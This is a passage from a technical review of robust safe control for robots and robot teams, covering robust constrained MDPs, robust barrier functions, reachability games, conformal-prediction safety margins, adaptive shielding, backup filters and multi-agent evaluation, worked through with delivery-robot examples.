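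Each update reduces only the larger of the two terms, so they can't cancel. An outer search finds the smallest budget $b$ that a safe policy can meet. If no delivery takes more than 64 seconds, the search first tries 32, then 16 if a safe policy can meet that budget or 48 if none can. Six steps locate the answer to within a second. On small, randomly generated problems with five constraints, the method quickly found safe policies with low task costs, while the Lagrangian method failed to find a safe policy in some settings.

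The same paper claimed the first guarantee of a near-optimal policy for RCMDPs, but an erratum on its first page now states that this main result is incorrect. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, explain the failure with an example that has three states, two actions and two possible models. A policy that always takes the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and one that always takes the second has a cost of 0.505. Yet any small change to the second policy makes its worst case even more expensive, so gradual improvement gets stuck there. (Def-MARL assumes fixed dynamics, so this example doesn't apply to it.)

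Their second result is that, for an RCMDP with several constraints, even deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This is true even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, which researchers often choose because they make problems with a single cost tractable. In such a set, an adversary picks the worst transition separately for every state and action. For example, a bin could be heavy whenever the robot brakes and light whenever it accelerates towards someone. A real bin has one weight, so a policy trained against this adversary can be too cautious. Looser structures, in which a few shared factors determine the dynamics everywhere, can reduce the excess caution.

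Ganguly and Ghosh avoid multipliers with a simple rule. If the worst-case safety cost is over its limit, the update reduces that cost, and otherwise it improves the worst-case reward. They prove that this finds a safe policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Ghosh also co-wrote the hardness result, and the two are compatible only if the guarantee depends on further conditions or some iterations take very long to compute (unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt). Ma and colleagues also drop the multipliers. They tested their method on two problems that are tiny compared with a warehouse: a grid world and a classic exercise with a car in a valley, where a comparable method without robustness could break the limit in the worst case.

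### A barrier with room for a disturbance

A robust CBF applies the worst case to each command instead of to an average. Suppose a disturbance $w$ from a bounded set $W$ adds to the robot's motion, so that $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+w$. The condition becomes

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)-\sigma(x)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),\qquad \sigma(x)=\max_{w\in W}\big(-\nabla h(x)^{\top}w\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the fastest that the disturbance can reduce $h$. A command that passes this test satisfies the ordinary condition for every disturbance in the set.

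Take the delivery robot facing a shelf, with $h$ the distance left before it reaches the half-metre limit. It can move towards or away from the shelf at up to 0.5 metres per second, and a sloping floor may push it towards the shelf at up to 0.3. If $u$ is its commanded speed away from the shelf and $\alpha(h)=h$, the condition is

$$u-0.3\ge -h\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u\ge 0.3-h$$

At the limit, the robot has to drive away at 0.3 metres per second, which is 0.2 below its maximum of 0.5. If the drift is 0.6 metres per second, the condition becomes $u\ge 0.6-h$. Within 10 centimetres of the limit, the robot would then have to exceed its maximum speed, so no permitted command is safe.

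The condition can also be misleading further out. At $h=0.2$ it requires a speed of 0.4, which the robot can reach. But even at full speed, the drift still carries the robot towards the boundary at 0.1 metres per second, so after one second it reaches the zone where no command satisfies the condition. This $h$ is therefore not a valid robust CBF, which must have a permitted command everywhere in its safe set.

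Engineers often don't know the worst effect exactly, so they use an upper bound for $\sigma$. Oh and colleagues explain that this can make a robust CBF more cautious than necessary. For example, if air from a loading door only pushes robots east, a bound that ignores direction would also restrict a robot that the air was pushing away from a shelf. Other methods keep the minimisation over disturbances inside the inequality, which reduces excess caution but requires a detailed model of how the disturbance acts.

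### A game against the disturbance

Reachability analysis finds the states from which the robot can stay safe, without relying on someone to guess a suitable $h$. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the robot's margin high and the disturbance tries to reduce it. Let $\ell(x)$ be the current safety margin, negative in a collision. The value function $V$ satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

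where $f(x,u,d)$ is the next state after command $u$ and disturbance $d$. $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if both sides play as well as possible. The disturbance moves second, so it can respond to each command. If $V(x)\ge 0$, some policy keeps the robot safe against every disturbance in the set, and no larger set of starting states has this property.

With a drift of 0.3, $V$ equals the current distance to the limit, because the robot can always hold its position. With a drift of 0.6, $V$ is negative everywhere, because the drift eventually pushes the robot past the limit from any distance. Solving the game therefore reveals the problem that the barrier condition did not detect at $h=0.2$.

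The traditional way to compute $V$ is to divide the state space into a grid and apply the equation repeatedly. With 50 points per dimension, the grid has 6.25 million points for a delivery robot described by its position, heading and speed, and about $2\times10^{20}$ for a drone with 12 state variables. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained networks on grid solutions for simple robot models. These networks avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed methods in simulations and in hardware experiments on ground and aerial robots.

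For larger models, Derajić replaced the grid with a search over extreme commands. If commands affect the motion linearly, the best evasive command at any instant is at a corner of the permitted range, such as full braking with full steering. The range for two commands has four corners, so a search five steps ahead checks 1,024 sequences. This approach produced candidate barriers for systems with up to 13 state variables.

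### Learned adversaries

Reinforcement learning can approximate the game between controller and disturbance in more dimensions. ISAACS, introduced in 2023 by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, trains one network as the controller, another as the disturbance and a third, the critic, to estimate the game's value. This training can fail if the controller learns to beat only its current opponent. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), ISAACS counters this by updating the disturbance and the critic more often than the controller and by keeping a leaderboard of past opponents, much like league play in drone racing.

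According to *MADR* (2025), ISAACS can still be unstable or need a lot of data on complex tasks, and it tends to be too cautious. *MAGICS* (2024), a successor to ISAACS, has a proof that training converges to a local equilibrium, where neither the controller nor its adversary can gain from a small change in strategy. A very different adversary could still defeat the controller. The method's test problems include a simulated running robot whose adversary applies extra torques to its paws.

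Oh and colleagues turned such a game into a safety filter for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. The disturbance could push on any point of the torso, in any direction, with a force of up to 50 newtons. A trial counted as a failure if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. A learned function $Q(x,u,d)$ gives the lowest margin that would follow from command $u$ and disturbance $d$, and the filter picks the command nearest to the nominal one that satisfies

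$$\min_{d}\ Q(x,u,d)\ \ge\ \beta(V(x))$$

where $\beta(V)$, which is at most $V$, sets how much of the margin has to remain after one step. Finding the worst $d$ for every possible command would take too long, so a trained disturbance network supplies it. The filter needs no equations for the robot's motion.

The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter and in 16% of them without one. A simpler filter, which switched from the nominal command to an emergency policy only at the last moment, kept it safe in 38%. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference between the two filters to errors in the learned values, which do more damage when the filter acts late.

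The test is less severe than it looks, because the disturbance network that attacked the robot was the same one the new filter used to predict attacks. The proof covers only disturbance policies close to that network. The robot was also simulated, and fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. On a pendulum, the learned safe set nearly matched the exact one computed on a grid. All 20 test runs from near the edge of the learned set stayed safe against disturbances computed for that controller, which is a fairer test, though on a much easier system.

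### Limiting how far the distribution can move

Distributionally robust methods bound the probability distribution instead of each disturbance. Training gives a nominal distribution of states, and the guarantee covers every distribution within a certain distance of it. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, July 2026) applied this idea to an unmanned aerial vehicle that learns from an expert's flights, using the 2-Wasserstein distance. When the nominal prediction is a single state, this is the root-mean-square distance between that state and the possible real ones.

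A small distance $\rho$ still allows rare, large errors. If $\rho$ is 2 centimetres, the vehicle could be exactly where the model predicts 95% of the time and 9 centimetres away the other 5%, because $\sqrt{0.05\times 9^2}\approx 2$. The method therefore requires the average over the worst $\delta$ of outcomes to be safe. For $n$ straight boundaries of the form $c_j^{\top}x\le d_j$, this becomes

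$$c_j^{\top}z+\frac{\|c_j\|}{\sqrt{\delta/n}}\,\rho\ \le\ d_j$$

where $z$ is the predicted next state. With two boundaries and $\delta=5\%$, the vehicle has to stay about $6.3\rho$ from each boundary, or 13 centimetres if $\rho$ is 2.

The method handles two causes of distribution shift separately. To limit drift from the policy's own errors, training matches both the expert's commands and how they change with the vehicle's position, so a vehicle slightly off course tends to respond as the expert would. An adaptive controller compensates for outside disturbances during flight, which bounds how far the real distribution can move from the nominal one. Training then uses the worst distribution within distance $\rho$ and penalises the policy whenever the safety condition fails.

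Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested the method in simulation. The expert flew a circle of radius 0.8 metres, and the safe region ended at 0.8 metres in two directions, so the expert apparently left no margin. Standard imitation entered the unsafe region with and without disturbances, and adding only the adaptive controller didn't prevent this. The full method followed the circle where there was room and cut inside it near the boundaries. The published results are plotted flight paths, with no violation rates. The safety condition enters training as a penalty, so the policy can accept some violation in exchange for closer imitation. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose $\rho$ empirically, so the experiment doesn't show that the true shift stayed within it.

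### Who chooses the set

A worst-case guarantee depends on its uncertainty set, which an engineer usually chooses. Records of past operation are of limited help in making that choice. Suppose the heaviest of the last 1,000 bins weighed 30 kilograms, and engineers adopt that as the limit. If future bins come from the same distribution, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. A warehouse with 5,000 deliveries a day can expect about five such bins on the first day.

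One way to set the limits on disturbances is to calibrate them from data and add a margin. LUCID, the method in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, treats safety as a game against an adversary inside a learned simulator. The adversary can alter the simulator's predictions only within the calibrated range, so engineers don't have to describe every physical disturbance. But calibration can't reveal a kind of disturbance that never occurred during data collection.

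Supporters of worst-case guarantees also argue that the other approaches depend on similar assumptions, such as the ranges in domain randomisation and the robot model behind a certificate. Stating the set explicitly lets a safety inspector challenge a particular number, such as the 30-kilogram limit.

### Just outside the set

The guarantee covers only disturbances within the stated set, and what happens beyond it depends on the system. Suppose the robot by the shelf plans for a drift of up to 0.3 metres per second and meets one of 0.35. If its nominal controller keeps driving towards the shelf, the filter holds the robot at the point where $0.3-h=0.35$, which is 5 centimetres past the limit. The error is small because the robot can still move fast enough to counter the drift. It could not counter a drift above 0.5 metres per second, whatever the filter did.

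When a robot brakes, even a small departure from the assumed limits can cause a collision. Suppose a robot travelling at 2 metres per second plans for a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and starts braking 0.8 metres from an obstacle. If the real deceleration is 2.4, or 4% lower, it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{2^2-2\times2.4\times0.8}=0.4$ metres per second. Engineers can test beyond the limits to find out what kind of failure to expect. Getting the robot itself to detect that it has left those limits is a separate problem.

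### Caution grows with the set

Planning for a larger set of disturbances extends the guarantee to stronger drift but makes the robot more cautious even in calm conditions. With no drift, a robot that plans for drift of 0.3 metres per second stops 30 centimetres before the limit, and one that plans for 0.45 metres per second stops 45 centimetres before it.

In a narrow space, this caution can rule out every command. Suppose the robot drives along an aisle 1.5 metres wide and has to keep half a metre from the shelves on both sides, which leaves a band half a metre wide. If it may drift sideways in either direction at up to 0.3 metres per second, the two shelves require

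$$0.3-h_1\ \le\ u\ \le\ h_2-0.3,\qquad h_1+h_2=0.5$$

where $u$ is its sideways speed away from the first shelf and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are its distances from the two limits. No value of $u$ satisfies both conditions anywhere in the aisle, even though the robot can easily counter the drift. With $\alpha(h)=2h$, which allows the robot to react later and more sharply, both conditions can hold. In this case the excess caution came from the choice of $\alpha$, and the drift itself was manageable.

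The exact reachability game adds no such excess caution, because it finds the largest set of safe states for the stated disturbances. If the robot is still too cautious, the set of disturbances has to shrink. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) object in *Neural Barriers* that a disturbance bound fixed in advance makes robust CBFs overly conservative, and they narrow the bound by estimating the disturbance during flight.

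### Every robot adds players

The grid needed to solve the joint game grows exponentially with the number of robots. With four state variables per robot and 50 grid points per variable, two robots need about $4\times10^{13}$ points and eight need about $2\times10^{54}$. Derajić avoids the joint game by using the pairwise barriers described earlier, but conditions that are safe for each pair can still conflict.

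The result also depends on what the game assumes about neighbours. The two delivery robots in the earlier head-on example need a gap of 1 metre if both brake. A robot that treats its neighbour as an adversary has to assume that the neighbour never brakes, so it needs 2 metres and must be able to reverse as fast as the neighbour drives. If it treats neighbours at both ends of an aisle this way, no gap is large enough and the value function is negative throughout the aisle, even though ordinary robots would stop.

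Engineers can narrow the set of behaviours they guard against by assuming that robots in their own fleet brake when they should, while keeping the full range for people and forklifts. The guarantee then depends on every robot in the fleet complying, as it does for certificates based on local interactions. Few experiments have tested this compromise. Ma and colleagues say a 2023 method for redistributing electric vehicles was the first to combine robustness and constraints for several agents in a real-world scenario, and that much of the area is unexplored. The quadruped and aerial-vehicle experiments each involved a single robot.

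## The case for correcting actions while the robot runs

A delivery robot designed to carry bins of up to 30 kilograms brakes early with every bin, even one that weighs two kilograms. The robot could instead work out the weight from how it responds to the first few commands. Floor grip, battery charge and the positions of nearby people are also easier to measure while the robot runs than to predict in a simulator a year earlier. Researchers who favour run-time correction therefore rely on a safety filter that uses current measurements.

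A run-time filter only has to be right about the current state and the next few seconds, whereas a certificate made in advance must hold in every state the robot might visit, which for seven neighbours could mean verifying $10^{28}$ boxes. Engineers can also add a filter to an existing policy and improve the filter later without retraining the policy. The filter in the shelf example already has these advantages, but its model of the robot is fixed. Newer methods correct the model as the robot moves, allow for the model's errors, or check that the robot can still stop.

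### A margin from past errors

Every prediction is slightly wrong, so a filter has to know how much room to leave. Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose that ten times a second the delivery robot predicts its next position and then measures how far off it was. After 99 steps it has 99 errors. If engineers permit a failure rate $\delta$ of 5%, the robot sorts its $n=99$ errors from smallest to largest and picks number

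$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.95\rceil=95$$

If the 95th smallest error is 4 centimetres, there is at least a 95% chance that the next prediction will be off by 4 centimetres or less.

The proof uses only ranks. The next error brings the total to 100, and it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors only if it ranks in the top five. The proof requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely.

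The errors needn't follow a bell curve, and the model needn't be good, since a poor model gets a wide margin. With fewer than 19 recorded errors, the formula gives no finite margin for a 5% failure rate, because it would need an error larger than any on record. At ten predictions a second, a 5% failure rate still allows a miss every two seconds on average, although most misses happen when the robot isn't close to anything.

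A moving robot violates the exchangeability condition because consecutive errors resemble each other and the floor can change. Robotics methods therefore use variants of the calculation that adjust the threshold during operation or give recent errors more weight.

### Inferring the load from recent motion

Adaptive shielding, the method that Kwon and colleagues tested on simulated point and car robots, combines such a margin with a model that adapts to hidden properties such as friction and mass. Before deployment, the method trains a few neural networks, called basis functions, on simulated episodes with different dynamics. A weighted sum of their outputs predicts the next state:

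$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The networks $g_i$ stay fixed after training. While the robot runs, it fits the coefficients $b_i$ to its recent transitions, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state.

In a simplified example, a delivery robot's speed changes by $b_1u-b_2v$ over one step, where $u$ is the motor command and $v$ is the speed. From a standstill, a command of 1 adds 0.2 metres per second, so $b_1=0.2$. At 1 metre per second, the same command adds only 0.1 because friction removes the other 0.1, so $b_2=0.1$. If a heavy bin then halves the speed gained from a standstill, $b_1$ drops to 0.1 and every later prediction takes the load into account. The learned basis functions are harder to interpret than these two terms, and noisy data require more than two transitions, but the fit remains fast because it only requires inverting a small matrix. Kwon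 and colleagues used three basis functions in most tests. The policy also receives the coefficients as extra inputs, so it can adapt too.

The shield samples several candidate commands from the policy and predicts where each would leave the robot and the obstacles one step later. Let $e(a)$ be the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle after command $a$, $d$ the required distance and $\Gamma$ the conformal margin. A command passes if

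$$e(a)>d+2\Gamma$$

The margin $\Gamma$ counts twice because the predictions for the robot and for the obstacle can both be off by that amount. With a required distance of 50 centimetres and a margin of 4 centimetres, a command passes if its predicted distance is at least 58 centimetres. Commands that leave 70 and 60 centimetres pass, and one that leaves 55 doesn't. The shield picks at random from the safest of those that pass. If the margin grows to 12 centimetres, the threshold rises to 74 and all three fail. The shield then picks the command with the largest predicted distance, but this doesn't guarantee the required 50 centimetres.

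This last case also appears in the method's guarantee. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which no command passes. If $\delta$ is 2% and a safe command always exists, the limit is 2%, or 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If no command passes at 5% of steps, the limit rises to 6.9%. The proof assumes that the shield samples enough candidates to find a safe command whenever there is one, and that the conformal margin covers the errors as intended. The first 100 steps of each episode run without the margin while the robot collects errors.

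Kwon and colleagues tested adaptive shielding on tasks with hidden parameters outside the training range. Unlike the competing methods, it had to infer these parameters. The full method, which combines the shield with a safety term in training, achieved high reward with few violations, or came close, in every task. The shield alone and the training term alone were less consistent. The same pattern appeared for a simulated running robot with a speed limit and 14 hidden parameters, including the lengths of its body segments.

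The shield added little running time. Episodes took at most 14% longer with the shield than without it (2.57 seconds instead of 2.26), and in one of eight tasks they were slightly shorter. The shield intervened between 6% and 23% of the time, depending on the task.

The benefit can be uneven within the training range. When Kwon and colleagues added their method to a Lagrangian version of PPO, the share of unsafe steps for a circling point robot fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%, depending on the number of candidates. Reward fell from 30.9 to between 25.7 and 28.8. For a car driving to a goal, the share of unsafe steps didn't fall (3.4% before, 3.4% to 3.8% after). Sampling more candidates didn't consistently help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which widen the margin and make the ranking of candidates unreliable.

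### Learning the wind in flight

Adaptive shielding can represent only dynamics that its basis functions can combine to produce. *Neural Barriers*, by Pan and colleagues, needs no training before the flight. It starts from a known model of the drone and learns the remainder, such as the push of the wind, from the flight itself:

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+d(x)$$

Here $d$ is the unknown disturbance. A small neural network estimates it as $\hat d$, and conformal prediction supplies a margin $D$ around that estimate. The filter requires the command to satisfy the CBF condition for the worst disturbance between $\hat d-D$ and $\hat d+D$. This is a robust CBF, except that the range of disturbances comes from recent measurements and changes during flight.

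A learning filter's caution varies with the margin of error in its drift estimate. Suppose the floor pushes the robot towards the shelf at 0.1 metres per second while the nominal controller keeps driving forward. A filter with a fixed drift bound of 0.3 stops the robot 20 centimetres short of the limit. Early in the run, a learning filter might estimate the drift correctly but with a margin of 0.25. It then allows for a drift of 0.35 and stops the robot 25 centimetres short, further away than with the fixed bound. Once the margin has shrunk to 0.05, it allows for 0.15 and lets the robot come within 5 centimetres. If the drift changes and the estimate gets worse, the margin widens and the robot backs away.

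The filter, the margin update and the network training run in parallel, so slow training doesn't delay control. The filter computes a command 100 times a second, the margin updates 10 times a second, and a newly trained network arrives about twice a second. With each new network, the method discards the old errors and collects new ones, so that the margin reflects data the network was not trained on.

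The drone can't measure the true disturbance, so *Neural Barriers* offers two ways to calculate $D$. The approximate way takes the measured change in velocity, subtracts what the known model predicts and treats the rest as the disturbance. The strict way avoids this step but needs limits on how fast things can change:

$$D=\tfrac12\big(L_t\,l_t+L_h\,l_h\big)+(L_h+2)\,q$$

The constants $L_t$ and $L_h$ bound how sharply the true and estimated disturbances vary with the state, and $l_t$ and $l_h$ bound how fast the true and predicted states change over time. The conformal margin on the predicted state is $q$. The first term remains even if every past prediction was perfect and $q$ is zero.

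Pan and colleagues simulated a robot whose reference path ran through an obstacle while a disturbance alternately pulled the robot in and pushed it away. They then flew a 38-gram Crazyflie drone in a figure of eight around two obstacles, with fans blowing at 7.6 metres per second. The table gives the share of time the robot spent inside the forbidden region and its average distance from the obstacle's boundary, over ten simulated runs and five flights.

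| Filter | Unsafe, simulation | Distance, simulation | Unsafe, flight | Distance, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, with an estimated bound on the disturbance | 0% | 1.59 m | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, with a linear model of the disturbance | 42.5% | 0.28 m | 53% | 0.06 m |
| *Neural Barriers*, approximate margin | 0% | 0.36 m | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| *Neural Barriers*, strict margin | 0% | 2.62 m | – | – |

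The approximate margin worked well in this test, although its guarantee depends on an approximation. It let the robot fly much closer to the obstacle than the worst-case filter did, and it was far safer than the older adaptive filter. The strict margin has better theoretical backing, but it kept the robot even further away than the worst-case filter did. Under steady disturbances, the strict margin was less cautious than the worst-case filter.

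In simulation the margin had to cover the true disturbance only 60% of the time, because a higher target made the robot too cautious at the start. The robot still avoided every violation, presumably because a wrong estimate causes harm only when the error points towards the obstacle and the filter has no slack left. The flights used a target of 90% and had violations. The drone in the table waited for 2,400 samples, or about 20 seconds of data, before it trained its first network. When it waited for only 500 samples, it spent 1.4% of the time inside the forbidden region, and its deepest intrusion averaged roughly 12 centimetres past a limit of 1 metre. These flights support a weaker claim than *Neural Barriers* makes. The paper claims safety at all times, subject to its probability bound and smoothness assumptions, but the flights had small, brief violations that were worst while the robot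 was still learning.

### Checking that the robot can still stop

Adaptive shielding looks one step ahead, which isn't enough for a robot that needs several steps to brake. SAFTER, the backup filter of Cinun and Hu, instead checks whether the robot could still stop safely if its forward, sideways and turning commands decayed to zero. If speed $v$ decays at rate $a$, the robot covers

$$\frac{v}{a}\big(1-e^{-a\tau}\big)$$

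in time $\tau$. At 1 metre per second and a decay rate of 2 per second, it needs half a metre to come to rest. With 40 centimetres to spare, the robot is safe at present, but the prediction has it reaching the obstacle after 0.8 seconds, so the state fails the check.

SAFTER runs this prediction at every control step. It treats each of the 120 laser readings as an obstacle point and tests the clearance from it at 20 moments along the stopping path, which gives 2,400 conditions. Further conditions cover the present clearance, the state at the end of the manoeuvre and the limits on the commands. SAFTER merges all of these into a single certificate $h_{\text{aug}}$, whereas an ordinary quadratic program would have to handle them all at once. It merges them with a smooth minimum, the function that CN-CBF applies to several obstacles. The result is never larger than the smallest of the $n$ margins,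 so if it is non-negative, every condition holds. It can be lower by up to $\ln(n)/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ sets the sharpness, so merging the conditions simplifies the problem but can make the robot more cautious than necessary.

With a single certificate, the CBF condition has the form $\mathbf a\,\hat u+b\ge 0$, where $\hat u$ is the command (strictly, an input that steers the actual command towards it), and $\mathbf a$ and $b$ depend on the state. The nearest command that satisfies it has an exact formula:

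$$\hat u^\star=\hat u_{\text{nom}}+\mathbf a^{\top}\,\frac{\max\{0,\,-(\mathbf a\,\hat u_{\text{nom}}+b)\}}{\|\mathbf a\|^2}$$

Suppose the policy proposes moving forwards at 1 metre per second with no sideways motion, and that $\mathbf a=(-2,1)$ and $b=1$. The left side of the condition is $-2+1=-1$, so the command violates it. The formula adds $(-0.4,\,0.2)$ to the command, which slows the robot to 0.6 metres per second forwards and moves it sideways at 0.2. The left side is now zero, and any smaller correction would leave it negative.

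Cinun and Hu timed the filter on a desktop graphics card. The full quadratic program took 30.5 milliseconds for one robot, a program with the single certificate took 5.7, and the closed formula took 2.5. Since the policy runs ten times a second, all three would be fast enough for one robot on that hardware. The difference matters more in training, where the filter must correct hundreds of simulated robots at once. For a batch of 100, the full program took 2.5 seconds and the formula still took 2.5 milliseconds. The formula also has a derivative, which lets the training algorithm compute how a change in the policy's proposed command would alter the filtered one.

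The proof that the robot stays recoverable applies to continuous time and a simplified model of the robot moving on a flat plane. The robot checks the stopping path only at the 20 sampled moments. The obstacle points come from one laser scan and stay fixed throughout the prediction, so a person could walk into the stopping path after the robot has approved it. Cinun and Hu leave moving obstacles and uneven ground to future work.

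The formula also has a weak point in tight spaces. The vector $\mathbf a$ is an average of the directions that would relieve each condition, with the most weight on the tightest condition. When obstacles on both sides are equally close, those directions cancel and $\mathbf a$ approaches zero. The formula then produces a very large correction, which the command limits reduce. Merging the conditions therefore simplifies the calculation but does not resolve a conflict between them.

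### Sharing the duty to avoid a collision

In a team, filters usually divide each pair's condition between the two robots, as the decentralised pairwise barriers do. If two robots approach each other at speeds $v_i$ and $v_j$ with $s$ metres to spare, the simple CBF condition and its division are

$$v_i+v_j\le s\qquad\Longleftarrow\qquad v_i\le w\,s\quad\text{and}\quad v_j\le(1-w)\,s$$

The equal split in the earlier example sets $w$ to one half. Engineers could give a fully loaded robot a larger share of the permitted speed, as long as both robots know the rule. People and forklifts, like shelves, take no share, but the robot must also allow for their motion.

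Dividing the limit among robots can restrict them more than safety requires. If one of the two robots in the earlier example is parked, the other must still keep to 0.3 metres per second, although 0.6 would be safe. A central computer would detect the unused share, but it would need the state and command of every robot in the area.

If all robots can stop instantly and do their share of the duty, standing still satisfies every condition and no conflict arises. The conflict in the narrow aisle occurred because the outer robots had already committed to their speeds. The conflict is harder to resolve when robots have limited brakes, and dividing the duty doesn't help. For example, a robot might stand still in an aisle while two others approach it from opposite ends at 1 metre per second, each with 0.4 metres to spare. All three can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared.

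Each pair passes its own check because 0.25 metres is enough if the approaching robot brakes and the middle one accelerates away from it. But the middle robot can't accelerate away from both. Together the outer robots need a full metre to stop and have only 0.8 metres, so at least one pair will break its minimum gap, even though the state that led here passed every filter. With half a metre on each side, the middle robot could have stayed put while the others stopped. When each side has between 0.25 and 0.5 metres, every pairwise check passes but no combination of actions preserves both minimum gaps.

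*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) calls this the leaky corner problem and addresses it together with gridlock, in which filters keep the robots safe but none of them gets through. Its method has two layers. A filter derived from reachability analysis handles immediate collisions, and a policy trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning is meant to keep the robots out of situations where the filter's constraints could conflict.

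To train the policy, the method first uses reachability analysis to estimate the region that is free of conflicts. The estimate is deliberately cautious and is expressed as a range around each robot. Training then discourages the policy from entering areas outside that region. In the aisle, the approaching robots would learn to slow down or wait before both came close to the one in the middle. The filter also operates during training, on a curriculum that balances safety against exploration, because a filter at full strength from the start could prevent the robots from trying anything useful.

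The policy learns to avoid the conflict region, but the robots can still cross it when the task requires. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* argues that this makes the robots less cautious than they would be under methods that build the constraints directly into learning. But it also means that avoiding conflicts depends on what the policy has learned. In a denser hall than those in training, the filter may again face conditions it can't satisfy. Run-time correction in a team therefore still depends partly on preparing the policy in advance.

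### A filter has its own model and sensors

Critics object that a filter, like a policy, can face conditions outside its range. Adaptive shielding chooses the best combination of its basis functions, but a jammed wheel that pulls the robot to one side may not resemble any combination of them. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may degrade or fail if its training data cover extreme dynamics poorly. They also warn that people may trust a probabilistic guarantee even when its assumptions don't hold.

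A margin based on past errors also reacts late. Suppose someone drops a heavy bin onto the robot and every new prediction error is larger than all the old ones. If the robot sets its margin to the 95th smallest of its latest 99 errors, the margin is still an old error until five new ones have arrived. At ten steps a second, that takes half a second, in which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre.

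The margin can fail to cover sensor errors. In the earlier example of a dusty scanner, the filter's prediction and the later measurement are too long by the same amount. The difference between them stays small, so the record of past errors doesn't reveal the problem and the margin stays small too.

Defenders of filters reply that a trained policy also contains a model of the world, and that nothing corrects that model once training ends. A filter can compare its predictions with what happens, so it soon widens its safety margin or updates its estimate after most changes in load, friction or wind. Its model can also be small enough to test thoroughly. SAFTER's safety model has three variables for the robot's position and heading and three for its commands, while the simulator used to train the policy had to represent the whole legged body. To guard against dust on the scanner, engineers can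 give the filter a second sensor, such as a simple proximity detector, that doesn't have the same fault.

These replies are strongest for a single robot whose conditions change slowly compared with its control rate, and weaker for sudden changes and crowded teams. Kwon and colleagues recommend treating a shield as one layer among several and testing it under harder shifts than those in their experiments. They also advise engineers to report how often the shield intervenes, which can help show when a robot is operating outside the conditions where the guarantee is reliable.

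## How safety with more agents is tested and scored

Large teams are hard to train, so researchers usually train a policy with a few agents, freeze the network, give a copy to every agent in a larger team and count the collisions. They repeat this test from many random starting positions, and with policies from separate training runs because the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in another.

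Zhang and colleagues tested GCBF+ with three trained policies on 32 random sets of starts and goals, for 96 runs per setting. Each run lasted 4,096 steps, or about two minutes at the time step they give for most of their robots. Even if none of the 96 runs had a collision, the true rate could be as high as 3% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. Three policies are also too few to show how often training goes wrong. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) used 10 scenarios and four random seeds.

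### Larger teams and denser teams

Some researchers enlarge the area in proportion to the team, which keeps the density of agents constant. Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a grid world with 2 to 128 agents to keep the task from getting harder as the team grew. Their model leaves out collisions, so the experiment illustrates the test design but is not evidence about safety. Other researchers add agents to an area of fixed size. The policies in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) were trained with three agents, then tested with more agents and more obstacles on a map of the same size. If safety drops in such a test, the cause could be the team's size, its density or the obstacles.

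The GCBF+ experiments included both kinds of test. Zhang and colleagues report the team sizes and the width of each square or cubic space, and the densities below are calculated from those figures.

| Setting | Agents | Width | Agents per unit of area or volume | Relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D training | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | – |
| 2D test without obstacles | 1,024 | 8 | 16 | 32 times |
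| Same test, car-like robots | 1,024 | 16 | 4 | 8 times |
| 2D test with obstacles | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 2 times |
| 3D training | 8 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3D test without obstacles | 1,024 | 4 | 16 | 16 times |
| 3D test with obstacles | 256 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 times |
| 3D test with obstacles | 1,024 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 times |

The same team of 1,024 agents can therefore be 32 times as dense as in training, or less dense. The obstacles in the obstacle tests were also no more tightly packed than in training. Training had 8 obstacles on a 4 by 4 area, or 0.5 per unit of area. The largest 2D test had up to 128 on a 32 by 32 area, or at most 0.125, and the 256-agent version reached 0.5. A high score in these tests is good evidence of safety in large teams at moderate density, but weak evidence of safety in crowds.

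The small teams in the obstacle-free tests were also less crowded than in training. Eight agents on an 8 by 8 area have a quarter of the training density, and it takes 32 agents to match it. Zhang and colleagues say the density rises more than 100-fold, which is correct from the smallest test to the largest, but the largest test has 32 times the training density.

The number of neighbours gives a better idea of what each robot has to handle. If $N$ agents are at random positions in a square of width $l$, and each senses others within a radius $R$, then

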